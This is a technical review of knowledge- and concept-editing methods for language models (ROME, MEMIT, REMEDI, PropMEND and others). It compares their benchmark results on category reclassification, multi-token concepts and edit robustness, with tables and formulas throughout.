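| Listed for both | Listed only for cats | Listed only for dogs |
|---|---|---|
| born in a litter, has fur, is domesticated, has four legs, kept as pets, walks | has claws, likes to chase, meows, baby is a kitten, eats meat | likes to fetch, barks, baby is a puppy, is a mammal |

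The old category has properties $p^{c}$ and the new one has properties $p^{c^*}$. Consistency is the share of correct answers about $p^{c^*} \setminus p^{c}$, the properties only the new category has (the middle column). Invariance is the share of correct answers about $p^{c^*} \cap p^{c}$, the properties both categories have (the first column). To test the sound, for example, the evaluator gives the model "A sound a Labrador makes is" and compares the probabilities of "bark", "chirp", "meow" and "moo". The answer is correct if "meow" has the highest probability. The wrong options include the old category's answer and a few random ones, so guessing would score about 25%.

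Two of the listed properties, having claws and eating meat, are also true of dogs, so by the definition of consistency, a model could get those questions right while still classifying the Labrador as a dog. This can't have inflated the scores much overall, because the unedited model scored only 0.14 on consistency.

### High edit success, low consistency

Powell and colleagues edited Llama-2 7B with fine-tuning, ROME and in-context editing, which puts a sentence such as "Imagine that a Labrador was a kind of cat" before each question. Edit success is the share of edits after which the model ranks the new category above the other options.

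| | Unedited | Fine-tuning | ROME | In-context | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit success | 0.03 | 0.98 | 0.78 | 1.0 | – |
| Invariance | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Consistency | 0.14 | 0.23 | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.86 |
| – typical members | 0.13 | 0.22 | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.86 |
| – rarer members | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.87 |

Fine-tuning almost always got the model to give the new category, but the model's consistency score rose only from 0.14 to 0.23, no better than guessing (0.25). That rise may not be progress. The unedited model scored below chance because it associated Labradors with barking and picked the old answer, so an edit that merely damaged this association would also push the score up towards 0.25.

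The invariance scores look better, but the edits contributed little to them. The unedited model already scored 0.78 because it associated Labradors with fur and four legs. Fine-tuning and ROME both lowered that score slightly. Only the in-context method raised it, perhaps because the word "cat" in the prompt also suggested that the animal has fur.

ROME's consistency of 0.43 is well above chance, even though the 22% of its edits that failed lower the average. If those edits left the properties unchanged, the successful ones must have averaged about 0.51, slightly higher than in-context editing. Some of the failures may come from the term in ROME's objective that preserves a subject's basic identity.

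ROME also works in only one direction. When Powell and colleagues reversed the question, as in "One type of cow is a", the ROME-edited model gave the newly moved member only 10% of the time. ROME's new value takes effect only when the model processes the word "Labrador", which doesn't appear in a question that mentions only cows. In-context editing scored a perfect 1.0 on every reversed measure, but Powell and colleagues distrust this result because the prompt had just mentioned the Labrador, which by itself makes the word more likely to come up again.

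### Is the comparison with people fair?

The human figures come from 19 participants, who each answered 100 questions, typically in about ten minutes. They agreed with the official answers 86.8% of the time. Powell and colleagues conclude that people are about twice as consistent as the best editing method.

People and models had different instructions, however. The participants first read that they should imagine an entity inheriting the properties of its category, so they knew the rule being tested. Their example was that a parrot that is a kind of fish has scales and swims. The in-context prompt asked the model to imagine the change but didn't state the rule. ROME involved no instruction and changed the model's weights as if the new category were a fact.

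Imagining something and believing it can lead to different answers. When biologists reclassified whales from fish to mammals, nobody concluded that whales had legs. Someone who came to believe that Labradors are cats could reasonably decide that some cats bark. The human study is good evidence that the questions are clear and the answer key is sensible, but weaker evidence about how people's beliefs would change after a real reclassification, which is closer to what ROME attempts. In-context editing is the fairer comparison, and there the gap between 0.47 and 0.86 is still large, though the missing rule may account for part of it.

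### Rarer members

Half the members in each category are typical, such as the Labrador, and half are rarer, such as the Pekingese. The typical ones appear about ten times as often in a large collection of training text. With ROME, consistency was 0.45 for rarer members and 0.40 for typical ones. The unedited model already had a difference of 0.02 in the same direction, and with in-context editing the difference was only 0.01. The advantage for rarer members is small, and Powell and colleagues give no margin of error for it.

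*LMEnt* (2025) offers a more precise explanation than rarity. In-context edits such as "The capital of France is Rome" succeeded most often when the subject and its original answer had rarely occurred together in the training text. A weak link between the subject and the new answer also helped. A Pekingese may therefore be easier to move because fewer sentences in the model's training text connect it with barking and fetching.

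### Why a new label doesn't bring the properties along

Language models generalize from one member of a category to another, but they may learn the category itself from the properties its members share. In *Latent Taxonomies*, Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues (2026) continued training Pythia and OLMo 2, two families of open models, on text about eight invented entities. Entities on the same branch of a small family tree shared invented properties, but no sentence named the branches. The researchers then taught the model a new property of one entity. For that entity's closest relative, the model came to assign this property a higher probability than the new properties of other entities. When the researchers removed the shared properties from the training text, this difference disappeared.

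By contrast, a TAXI edit supplies the category's name but none of its properties, while everything else the model has learned about Labradors still groups them with dogs. In a second experiment, Sobotka and colleagues trained a model on one grouping and then regrouped the same entities through further training. The old grouping faded, but the model learned the new one less well than a model that had never seen the old one, which suggests that such leftover associations matter.

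Prompts were more flexible. In Pythia 1B and OLMo 2 1B, a few examples in the prompt were enough to override the grouping stored in the weights. This agrees with TAXI, where in-context editing slightly outperformed ROME. However, Sobotka and colleagues' prompts listed properties, so they contained much more information than a new category name.

### A newer test with cities and countries

In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on newer models, Llama 3 and Qwen3. They changed only an item's direct parent and checked the levels above it. If they move Tokyo from Japan to China, the model should still place it in Eastern Asia and Asia. If they move it to France, the model should also place it in Western Europe and Europe.

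Their method leaves the weights unchanged. It uses a linear map to approximate how the model gets from the vector for "Tokyo" to the vector for "Japan", then inverts that map to find a direction that represents "part of Japan". While the model runs, the researchers subtract this direction from Tokyo's vector in every layer and add the one for "part of France".

On Llama 3.1 8B, a move within the same region put the new country ahead of the old one in 42% of cases and left the region and continent unchanged in 85%. A simpler method, which uses the average vector of each country's cities as the direction, preserved region and continent in 87% of cases but changed the country in only 29%. As with invariance in TAXI, the weakest edit scored best on preserving what should not change.

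For moves to another continent, the new country overtook the old one in 30% of cases, the new region in 56% and the new continent in 63%. The continent changed about twice as often as the country even though nobody edited it directly, so its change can't always have followed from a change of country. More likely, the direction for "part of France" contains much of the direction for "part of Europe", and that part is easier to transfer. Sakata and colleagues note that their results don't establish that changes spread step by step through the hierarchy. Across the four models, the required changes succeeded in only 30% to 45% of cases, averaged over five domains that also include people and organisms.

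### Adding one property to a concept

An editor can also start from a property and see what else changes. An olive made of metal, for example, should become shiny and stop being edible. Hernandez, Li and Andreas (2023), in *Inspecting and Editing Knowledge Representations in Language Models*, test such edits with a method called REMEDI, which turns a description in ordinary words into a change to a concept's vector:

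$$z = h_{\mathrm{entity}} + W h_{\mathrm{attr}} + b$$

Here $h_{\mathrm{entity}}$ is the model's vector for "olive" in one layer, and $h_{\mathrm{attr}}$ is the average of its vectors for the words "is made of metal". The matrix $W$ and the vector $b$ convert the description into a vector that can be added to the olive's. The sum, $z$, replaces the olive's vector while the model runs. ROME has to run gradient descent again for every fact, but REMEDI learns $W$ and $b$ once, from thousands of examples, and can then apply descriptions that weren't in those examples.

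REMEDI's training adjusts $W$ and $b$ until the model gives a suitable continuation. For instance, if John plays the oboe, "John went to work at" should continue with "the concert hall". A second loss term penalises changes to the model's predictions for the words between the name and that continuation, and an optional third term lowers the probability of the old answer.

In the concept experiment, Hernandez and colleagues used GPT-J and a published collection of properties that people associate with 541 everyday nouns. They distinguished properties that tend to accompany the new property, the concept's original properties, and random properties. The changes below are averages in percentage points. Agreement is the correlation between the model's probabilities and human judgments.

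| Properties | Change after stating the new property in the prompt | Change with REMEDI | Agreement before | Agreement with REMEDI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlated with the new one | 0.4 | 7.1 | 0.11 | 0.29 |
| Original | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.26 | 0.19 |
| Random | 0.0 | 0.2 | – | – |

In one example, the property "is used for chopping wood" was added to seven concepts. Properties correlated with it ended up with high probabilities, while the concepts' original properties and unrelated properties ended up with lower ones. Over the whole test set, the probabilities of original properties rose in some cases and fell in others, with an average change of only half a point and a standard deviation of 3.6 points.

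Agreement with human judgments fell for the original properties and rose for the correlated ones. Some or all of the fall may be appropriate, because the human judgments describe an ordinary olive, and a model that carries the edit through to related properties should no longer match them on whether the olive is edible. The figures don't separate these appropriate changes from changes to properties that should have stayed the same.

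Hernandez and colleagues conclude that their edits change a concept's relations as a whole and don't merely prime the model to produce certain words. The training data weakens this conclusion. They trained REMEDI on 5,000 pairs of properties that often occur together, rewarding it when adding the first property made the second more likely. REMEDI generalized to other pairs, but the rise in correlated properties is still what they trained it to produce. That makes the rise weaker evidence that GPT-J would infer on its own that metal things are shiny.

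Editing an individual fact with the same method can change more than that fact. After an edit that made opera the field of the mathematician Leonhard Euler, GPT-J described him as a composer born in Venice, which is wrong for Euler but plausible for an opera composer. After an edit that gave Wiener schnitzel a Japanese origin, the model described it as an anime series. The vectors that REMEDI adds in these edits are often several times as long as the ones they modify, which may be why they sometimes overwhelm the original subject.

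### Statements with more than one right answer

MEMIT needs a single new answer for each edit, but many ordinary statements about concepts can be completed correctly in several ways. An apple can be green, red or yellow, but not transparent. *Editing Common Sense in Transformers* (Gupta, Mondal and colleagues, 2023) therefore uses GPT-2 Large and GPT-2 XL to classify whole statements, such as "Soil absorbs oil", as true or false. An edit changes that classification instead of the last word of the sentence.

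This required three further changes. Gupta and colleagues first had to fine-tune the models on the task, because the untrained judgments were close to chance (51% to 52% correct for GPT-2 XL) and causal tracing found no clear pattern in them. Fine-tuning raised accuracy to about 77% on one dataset and 74% on the other. They also let the edit act on the verb or the object as well as the subject, because the truth of "soil absorbs oil" depends on all three words. Finally, while the original method picks the layer with the largest effect in causal tracing and the four before it, theirs also considers groups of neighbouring layers with the highest average effect.

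These changes to MEMIT raised GPT-2 XL's F1 score, a measure of overall accuracy, from 90.5 to 95.1 on one dataset and from 90.3 to 92.3 on the other. The best word to edit was the verb for physical statements. For the other dataset, it was the subject on the statements used to tune the method and the object on new ones.

The edited models had mixed scores on Gupta and colleagues' tests of related statements, although the researchers say they perform well. Editing at the verb corrected 88% of the physical statements that the model had originally misjudged. After the edit, the model judged only 37% of paraphrases correctly, up from 34%, and 42% of the neighbouring judgments that should have stayed the same changed. The edit also failed much more often when the verb was replaced with a synonym than when the object was, which suggests that the change depended heavily on the particular verb.

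The effect on reasoning was even weaker. If a model learns that furnishings don't make noise, it should also classify "furnishings are inanimate objects" and "inanimate objects can't make noise" as true. On such supporting statements, the model scored 31% both before and after the verb edits. Long fine-tuning reached 62%, but it also changed about three quarters of the judgments that should have stayed the same. Every supporting statement in this test is true, so a model can raise its score by answering "true" more often.

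### Training an editor on the consequences

The methods so far teach the model one statement and leave it to infer the consequences, except for REMEDI, which trains on related properties. In *PropMEND*, Liu, Durrett and Choi (2025) make those consequences the goal of training. Their method builds on MEND, an older technique that makes edits with a second network, called a hypernetwork.

When a model learns a sentence by gradient descent, the gradient for a weight matrix $W$ is a product of two vectors at each token, $\delta u^{\top}$. The vector $u$ is the input to the matrix, and $\delta$ describes how its output should change. MEND's hypernetwork takes these two vectors and returns altered versions, $\tilde\delta$ and $\tilde u$, which give the edited matrix

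$$\tilde W = W - \alpha\,\tilde\delta\,\tilde u^{\top}$$

where $\alpha$ is a learned step size. Training the hypernetwork means making many practice edits and checking what the edited model does. MEND checks whether the model answers a paraphrase of the edited question. PropMEND checks whether it answers questions that follow from the fact, by minimising

$$L_e = -\frac{1}{P}\sum_{i=1}^{P}\log p_{\tilde W}(a_i \mid q_i)$$

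where $q_i$ is one of $P$ such questions and $a_i$ its answer. In both methods, a separate term penalises changes to the answers to unrelated questions.

The edits available for training an editor may depend on the target edit's level in a hierarchy. *KnowledgeSmith* (2025) reports edits with the original MEND at three levels. The lowest level was usually the easiest to change. In biology, for example, accuracy with 1,000 training examples was 46.2% at the lowest level and 38.9% at the top. But edits at the top affected lower levels more than edits at the bottom affected higher ones. By that result, moving a Labrador into another category should be easier than changing a fact about all dogs, but should have less effect on anything else.

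Liu, Durrett and Choi first tested PropMEND on RippleEdit, a collection of edits with questions about their consequences. One edit gives the musician Prince a new sibling, the medieval politician Nicholas Carminowe. The model can answer a question about the siblings of "Prince Roger Nelson" by repeating the name in the edit. To answer a question about the professions of Prince's siblings, it must combine the edit with a fact it learned before the edit.

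Of the 2,959 test questions whose answers an edit should affect, 1,373 had an answer that appeared word for word in the edited fact, so a model could get them right by copying. Over the whole test set, including questions that the edit should leave alone, the share was 31.9%. The percentages below are for Llama-3.2-1B:

| Method | Answer appears in the edit | Answer has to be worked out |
|---|---|---|
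| No edit | 11.6 | 9.2 |
| Further training on the fact | 76.0 | 7.8 |
| MEMIT (better of two versions) | 22.5 | 12.7 |
| Fact placed in the prompt | 36.7 | 22.4 |
| PropMEND | 75.7 | 22.4 |

A single combined score would have been misleading, because it would have risen from about 10% to 39% after ordinary further training, even though that training made the model slightly worse at working out consequences. On the harder questions, PropMEND did much better than the other weight edits but no better than placing the fact in the prompt.

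Some of PropMEND's gain may have come from something other than the edited fact, because accuracy also rose from 27.7% to 35.4% on questions that the edit should not affect and whose answers it didn't contain. The hypernetwork may have learned something general about this kind of question, which would also raise accuracy on questions about the edit's consequences.

RippleEdit's questions also often require background knowledge that a small model lacks. The researchers therefore built a second dataset from well-known entities such as countries, species and languages. A typical edit introduces an invented person who was born in the United States, and the model must then name the currency of the country where that person was born. With PropMEND, Qwen2.5-1.5B answered 64.0% of these questions correctly, about as many as with the fact in the prompt (63.1%). A version that edits fewer layers scored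 56.7%, but only 10.6% when the researchers trained its hypernetwork on paraphrases instead of consequences.

The skill carried over poorly to new material. When neither the things nor the kinds of question had appeared in the hypernetwork's training, accuracy fell to 17.7%, compared with 9.1% for the unedited model and 51.9% with the fact in the prompt. Making the hypernetwork about twenty times larger and training it on 30,000 examples instead of 4,000 raised accuracy on familiar material to 98.5%, but accuracy on new material was still only 17.8%. A hypernetwork trained on dogs that become cats might therefore learn that they should meow, but still fail when a trumpet becomes a piano.

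## Building one concept from several tokens

ROME makes a model treat a Labrador as a cat by changing what one MLP layer returns at the last token of "Labrador". This works only if the model has assembled the concept by that token and other mentions of the concept lead to a similar vector. Often they don't, because a concept isn't confined to one position in a text. The tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens, splits many words into fragments, such as "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness". One thing can also have several names, such as "Slovenia" and "Republic of Slovenia". After the model has processed a name, later tokens can carry the concept too, even when they are about something else.

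### The inner lexicon

Researchers call the joining of fragments into words detokenization. Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, proposed that models do this with an inner lexicon, a store of words larger than the tokenizer's vocabulary. They gave Llama-2-7B real words and nonsense words made by shuffling fragments. A simple classifier told the two apart with 89% accuracy from the vector at the last fragment, but only 61% from the vector at the fragment before it. The model seems to recognise a word once it is complete.

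Kaplan and colleagues also split ordinary one-token words, such as "cats" into "ca" and "ts". For 93.2% of them, the vector at the last fragment matched the original word better than it matched any other token in at least one layer. Words that always take several tokens have no single-token version to compare with, so the researchers inserted the last fragment's vector into a new prompt and asked the model to repeat the word. For 22.6% of these words, this failed with vectors from every layer. The model may represent some of them in a form that the test misses, but an editor can't assume that every name ends up as one usable vector.

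In this account, attention first gathers the earlier fragments at the last one, and MLP layers then retrieve the whole word. To test the second step, Kaplan and colleagues removed the MLP outputs that matched the whole word, which came from only about 5% of the layers. Recovery of words such as "eating", split into "eat" and "ing", fell from 85% to 18%. The model also became worse at recalling facts. When country names were split in two, it named the right capital 88% of the time, compared with 74% after the researchers removed random MLP outputs and 41% after they removed those that carried the country's name.

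Part of this joining can be seen in a model's weights, without running the model. In *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025) calculated which earlier tokens each token attends to most in GPT-2's first attention layer, ignoring position. For "tarian" the top result was "Liber", and for "Jackson" the list included "Peter", "Jesse" and "Michael". This layer therefore links the parts of a person's name as well as the pieces of a split word.

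### How Llama 2 joins two fragments

Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, traced the process to individual components. They took 8,933 English words that Llama-2-7B normally processes as one token and split them into fragments. They measured success by the cosine similarity between the vector at the last fragment and the vector for the intact word, both taken near the end of the model. A score of 1 means the two vectors point in the same direction.

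Whether a model treats a split word like the intact word can depend on where the split falls. When "advanced" is split into "ad" and "vanced", the model predicts continuations such as "technology", much as it does after the intact word. When it is split into "advance" and "d", the model predicts "raft" and "iet", as if the "d" were the start of "draft" or "diet".

To separate the work of attention from that of the MLP, Busigin and Pinter built pairs of words that share one fragment. For example, "po" plus "or" succeeds with a score of 0.91, while "err" plus "or" reaches only 0.48. The last fragment is the same in both, so the difference must come from what attention brings over from the first. The researchers copied single internal states from the successful word into the failed one and measured how far the result moved towards "poor". Copying the attention output of layer 1 closed 53% of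 the gap, more than any other single component. (They count layers from zero, so layer 1 is the second layer.)

Other pairs share the first fragment, such as "fo" plus "lder" and "fo" plus "od". Attention transfers nearly the same signal for both words, and copying its output closed only 1% of the gap, while copying the layer 1 MLP output closed 53%. Attention therefore passes along a signal that depends on the earlier fragment, and the MLP combines it with the last one. The signal is faint, since the three attention heads (parallel units within the layer) that carry most of it write vectors whose average cosine similarity with the intact word's starting vector is only 0.053.

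Busigin and Pinter reject the idea that the MLP looks up a finished word under a discrete key. When they scaled the MLP's output from zero to full strength, the similarity rose smoothly from 0.78 to 0.95. This is weak evidence against a lookup, because adding a growing share of a retrieved vector would also change the result smoothly. The disagreement with Kaplan and colleagues is also smaller than it sounds, since they had described their lexicon as "soft", with several vectors combining to form each word.

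### Longer words and other models

Words with more fragments take more layers to combine, though each extra fragment adds fewer layers. In Llama-2-7B, the vector at the last fragment closes 80% of the gap by layer 2 for two-fragment words and by layer 6 for six-fragment words. The intermediate fragments pass information along to the last one. When Busigin and Pinter corrupted all the intermediate positions of five-fragment words, the similarity score dropped by up to 21%.

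Busigin and Pinter found the same division of labour between attention and MLP in twelve models from eight families, but the depth varied with how each model encodes word order. Rotary encoding rotates the vectors inside attention so that scores depend on the distance between tokens. Older models learn a separate vector for each position. Busigin and Pinter put the range at 1 to 5 layers with rotary encoding and 5 to 10 with learned positions. The table gives the first layer at which the gap was 80% closed.

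| Position encoding | Models | Two fragments | Four fragments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotary | GPT-J, Llama-2-7B, Gemma-2-2B, three Pythia models | 1–3 | 5–6 |
| ALiBi (a penalty for distance) | BLOOM-7B1 | 5 | 17 |
| Learned | GPT-2 Large, GPT-2 XL, GPT-Neo, two OPT models | 5–10 | 11–17 |

The split did not correspond to differences in size, width, tokenizer or training data. Busigin and Pinter suggest that an attention head with access to relative positions can pick out the previous token in one step, while learned positions require several, but they haven't tested this.

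In GPT-2 XL, a four-fragment word reaches the threshold at layer 17, the same layer that ROME usually edits (the eighteenth, counting from one). In GPT-J, it reaches the threshold at layer 5, but MEMIT starts editing at layer 3. For long names, MEMIT may therefore take its first keys before the model has finished assembling the name.

A probe can detect early on whether the joining will succeed. In Llama-2-7B, Busigin and Pinter subtracted the average layer 2 vector for failed splits from the average for successful ones and used the resulting direction as a probe. Its AUROC, the chance that a random success scores higher than a random failure, was 0.94 for isolated words and 0.97 for words in sentences. These figures somewhat overstate the probe's performance because the researchers left out the middle 60% of cases and kept only the clearest successes and failures.

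All these experiments require an intact one-token version of the word for comparison, so they do not show whether the mechanism also builds the concept "Victoria University Press", which has no one-token version.

### Finding a concept away from its name

A model can also represent a concept whose name appears nowhere in the text. Asked for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, it needs the concept "spider" to arrive at 8. To find such concepts, Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. It translates a vector from the middle of the model into a ranked list of words that the vector tends to make the model write, immediately or later:

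$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\mathrm{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad \mathrm{lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the residual stream after layer $\ell$ at position $t$, and $h_{\mathrm{final},t'}$ is the stream after the last layer at the same or a later position. The derivative describes how a small change in $h_{\ell,t}$ shifts $h_{\mathrm{final},t'}$. Averaging it over positions and 1,000 prompts gives the matrix $J_\ell$, which captures the general tendency rather than effects peculiar to one prompt. The model uses the matrix $W_U$ to turn its final vector into a score for every token. Together, $J_\ell$ and $W_U$ give each token in the vocabulary its own direction in every layer.

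The researchers also used these directions to swap one concept for another. They measured how much of the "spider" and "ant" directions the stream contained, exchanged the two amounts, and left everything else unchanged. The model then answered 6 instead of 8. On 50 such prompts, the answer matching the new concept ranked first 54% of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. A single swap can change the answers to several kinds of question. When the researchers swapped France for China, the model gave China's capital, language and continent. Across sixteen kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, 76 of 192 such swaps succeeded.

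An edit can change what a model reports about a concept without changing other behaviour that depends on it. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" at the tokens of the question that followed. The model then said the language was French and named Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in it. But it still continued the passage in Spanish when asked, and it still noticed a French sentence inserted into the text. The swap left the passage's own tokens unchanged, so the model could still use them, along with directions that the J-lens doesn't capture.

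### One vector for "black hole"

The J-lens only has directions for single tokens. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, 2026) shows the problem with a prompt about the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light. To answer "event horizon", the model should first infer "black hole". In layer 24 of Llama-3.1-8B, the J-lens ranks "black" eighth, but that token could equally be part of "black coffee". Adding the directions for "black" and "hole" doesn't solve this in general, because the sum is the same for "hole black".

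Their method, Concept Lens, starts from highly ranked tokens such as "black" and has the model complete them into candidate concepts. It then derives one vector for each candidate by asking the model to remember it while processing an unrelated sentence, "The capital of France is Paris". The vector comes from the positions in that sentence, after the candidate's own tokens:

$$v_C = \sum_t \alpha_t\,\big(h_t(C) - \mu_t\big)$$

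$h_t(C)$ is the stream at position $t$ when the candidate is $C$, and $\mu_t$ is the background at that position, which relates to Paris, not the candidate. The weights $\alpha_t$ add up to 1, and the researchers set them using one-token concepts. To use a concept's direction in another layer, they look for the vector there with the most similar effect under the J-lens. Concept Lens then ranks the candidates by how closely their directions align with the vector being inspected.

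To check whether $v_C$ preserves a concept's identity, Gong and colleagues split 500 words that are single tokens in all five of their models, for example "airport" into "air" and "port". They derived a vector from each word's fragments and found the closest of the 500 J-lens directions. That direction belonged to the right word in 98.0% to 99.8% of cases, depending on the model. The direction for "air" alone, or the average of the directions for "air" and "port", identified the right word at most 66.8% of the time. The result also confirms that later tokens can carry a concept, at least when the prompt includes an instruction to keep it in mind. Like the split-word experiments in Llama 2, though, the test only covers words that also exist as one token.

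Finding an unnamed concept is harder than recovering a split word. Gong and colleagues wrote 2,400 prompts that each imply a concept of several tokens, and counted a success if the concept ranked among the top ten in any layer within a middle band. Across five models from 8 to 70 billion parameters, Concept Lens succeeded on an average of 36.6% of the prompts with the J-lens and 54.5% with the R-lens, compared with 21.7% for Template Lens, an earlier method with a fixed list of concepts. The R-lens is a variant of the J-lens that calculates the derivatives with a modified backward pass, according to the download page *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts*.

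Much of that difference comes from the candidate lists, since Template Lens's list contained only 25.7% of the concepts sought. When the researchers added the right concept to every list, Concept Lens ranked it in the top ten for 80.2% to 98.8% of the prompts, and Template Lens did so for 67.5% to 80.8%. The two methods then performed almost equally well on Llama-3.3-70B.

### Swapping concepts of several tokens

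Gong and colleagues also used their vectors to change answers. They paired prompts with the same kind of question about different concepts, then removed one concept's direction from the stream and added the other's. If the swap works, the model should answer as it would for the partner prompt. The table shows, for the J-lens, the percentage of cases in which the old and new answers were among Llama-3.1-8B's ten most likely next tokens.

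| Change to the stream | New answer in top ten | Old answer still in top ten | New answer in, old answer out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the old concept, add the new one | 45.5 | 17.2 | 38.2 |
| Only add the new one | 39.6 | 38.7 | 22.2 |
| Only remove the old one | 4.0 | 33.1 | 1.7 |
| Add a random direction of equal size | 3.6 | 89.6 | 1.6 |

The random direction hardly affected the old answer, so the effect depends on the concept and not just on the size of the change. Removal alone left the old answer in the top ten a third of the time, which suggests that the model can reach it in other ways. Across all five models and both lenses, full swaps moved the new answer into the top ten and the old one out of it in 15.7% to 59.4% of trials. The top ten is a lenient criterion, and these figures are not comparable with the 54% to 70% for the Claude models, where the new answer had to rank first.

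### Keys that miss other names

ROME's key depends on how the model has combined the last token of the subject's name with the ones before it. Suppose an edit moves Slovenia from Europe to Antarctica. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in *Keys to Robust Edits* that such an edit often fails when the prompt uses "Republic of Slovenia" instead.

They compared keys in Llama-2 using the same weighted inner product as in the fraction $p$, scaled so that the original key scores 1. For rephrased names, the similarity generally fell below 0.4, sometimes to the level of random keys. When a long unrelated text preceded the prompt, the similarity ranged from 0.2 to 0.9. If the two keys are about equally long, a similarity of 0.4 means the rephrased name receives only about 40% of the change, which may be too little to replace the old answer.

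The edits were accordingly less reliable when the prompt changed. On Llama-2-7B, ROME succeeded on 100% of the original prompts, but on 61.0% with a rephrased subject and 89.8% after a long unrelated text. MEMIT did somewhat better on these changed prompts, with 73.3% and 92.3%. Yan and colleagues also shuffled the tokens within each name, which reduced ROME's success to 13.0%. This result is less worrying because a scrambled name often doesn't refer to anything, so a precise edit arguably shouldn't respond to it.

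Some unrelated keys were also too similar. One of the closest matches for Michael Jordan was the token "Kobe" in a sentence about career assists. Widening the key to cover more names could therefore make an edit affect other subjects.

Yan and colleagues propose a small added network that detects rephrasings of the subject and moves their keys towards the edited key. It raised ROME's success on rephrased subjects from 61.0% to 88.0% for names used to train the network, and from 62.6% to 75.5% for new ones, while locality fell from 96.1% to 94.6%. The engineer has to supply the rephrasings, such as "publishing house" and "press" for "publisher", and someone has to decide whether each name stands for the same concept.

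### Keys that change too much about one subject

The same key can also be too broad in another way. *Relation Also Knows* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a ROME edit that makes the German footballer Marco Reus a British citizen. After the edit, the model also gives British answers about his wife and other unrelated matters.

This happens because each token in these models can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. In "Marco Reus is a citizen of", the words about citizenship come after the name, so at the last token of "Reus" the model has no information about whether the prompt concerns his citizenship or his wife. The key is therefore the same in both cases, and ROME's new value takes effect in both.

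To measure this, the researchers asked edited models for other facts about the same subject and recorded how often the correct answer was still more likely than the edit's new answer. An unedited model scores 100% by construction. GPT-2 XL scored only 41.1% after ROME edits, so for most of these questions it gave a new answer such as "Britain" a higher probability than the correct one.

Liu and colleagues developed an alternative, RETS, which takes its key from the last token of the whole prompt, in a later layer. By then the model has processed both the subject and the relation. Its formula also has a term that protects other subjects from the edit.

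| Model | Method | New answer on paraphrases | Other subjects, same relation | Same subject, other relations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | ROME | 96.4 | 76.0 | 41.1 |
| GPT-2 XL | RETS | 71.5 | 68.6 | 78.5 |
| GPT-J | ROME | 99.0 | 79.4 | 48.5 |
| GPT-J | RETS | 74.2 | 65.5 | 83.3 |
| Llama-2 7B | ROME | 93.4 | 77.4 | 53.6 |
| Llama-2 7B | RETS | 74.6 | 72.3 | 83.1 |

RETS protects the subject's other relations much better, but it carries over less well to paraphrases and does more damage to other subjects. Without the extra term, the score for other subjects on GPT-2 XL drops to 35.1%, because the key then mostly represents "is a citizen of", so the edit makes other people British too.

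An engineer editing a concept partly wants the edit to spread to other relations. When ROME reclassifies a Labrador as a cat, the new value affects every question that names the Labrador and may push each answer towards words associated with cats. This could explain some of ROME's lead over fine-tuning in consistency on TAXI. If so, the same spillover that produces the answer that Marco Reus has a British wife would count as a success when it produces the answer that a Labrador meows, even if the model hasn't inferred anything from the new category.

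## Tracing a concept through the layers

Models represent a concept across their layers as well as across the tokens of a text. Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to locate facts, and this led them to edit the middle MLP layers. Wang and colleagues traced the concept "publisher" in the same way, and they suggest the result may explain why edits that change a model's definition of a concept often don't change which members the model assigns to it.

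### The trace of "publisher"

Wang and colleagues used Llama-2-7B-Chat, which has 32 layers. They added noise to the names in three kinds of prompt, restored one internal state at a time, and averaged the results over the instances of "publisher". The table shows which parts of the model contributed most to recovering the answer.

| Prompt | Names corrupted | Early site | Late site |
|---|---|---|---|
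| "[instance] is a type of" | Instance | MLP | Attention |
| "The definition of [concept] is" | Concept | MLP and attention | Attention in the middle layers, MLP in the last few |
| "Whether [instance] is a type of [concept]" | Instance and concept | Attention in the first ten layers | Last token, the strongest effect overall |

Early recall of an instance, such as Victoria University Press, depended mainly on MLP layers, as it does for facts, while early attention also mattered for the concept itself. When the prompt named both the instance and the concept, the strong attention effects moved to what Wang and colleagues call the "top ten layers". They seem to mean the first ten, since they then describe them as earlier layers.

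They suggest that this may explain the results of their edits. ROME and MEMIT rewrite only MLP weights, which may be enough to change a definition because MLP layers help to recall it. But if the link between an instance and its concept depends on early attention, these methods don't change that part of the model.

The explanation doesn't account for the differences between methods. Fine-tuning and ROME both changed a single MLP layer of this model, yet ROME changed far more of the membership answers. Attention layers after the edited MLP can also pass on the new content it writes, even though their own weights are unchanged, so the order of the layers may matter as much as their type.

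The three prompts also ask for different kinds of answer (a category, a definition, and a yes or no), which may explain some of the contrast between instances and concepts. Tracing "The definition of Victoria University Press is" would help separate the effect of the question type from a difference between instances and concepts. Besides "publisher", Wang and colleagues show only "school", which looked similar. Results for two concepts in one model from 2023 can suggest a hypothesis about concepts in general but aren't enough to establish it.

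Aljaafari, Carvalho and Freitas (2024), in *The Mechanics of Conceptual Interpretation in GPT Models*, traced concepts from definition to word. They gave models such as GPT-J a dictionary definition, for example "work done by one person or group that benefits another", and had them name the word, "service". They then corrupted the definition and restored parts of the model. The important MLP states were confined to short stretches and closely tied to particular words of the definition. The effects of attention were spread out and stronger in the higher layers, whereas Wang and colleagues stress early attention.

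The two results don't necessarily conflict. A model given the word "publisher" can start retrieving information about the concept at that token, but a model given a definition has to combine information from many words before it can identify the concept. The layers that matter may therefore depend on the question as much as on the concept.

### Why a concept takes up many layers

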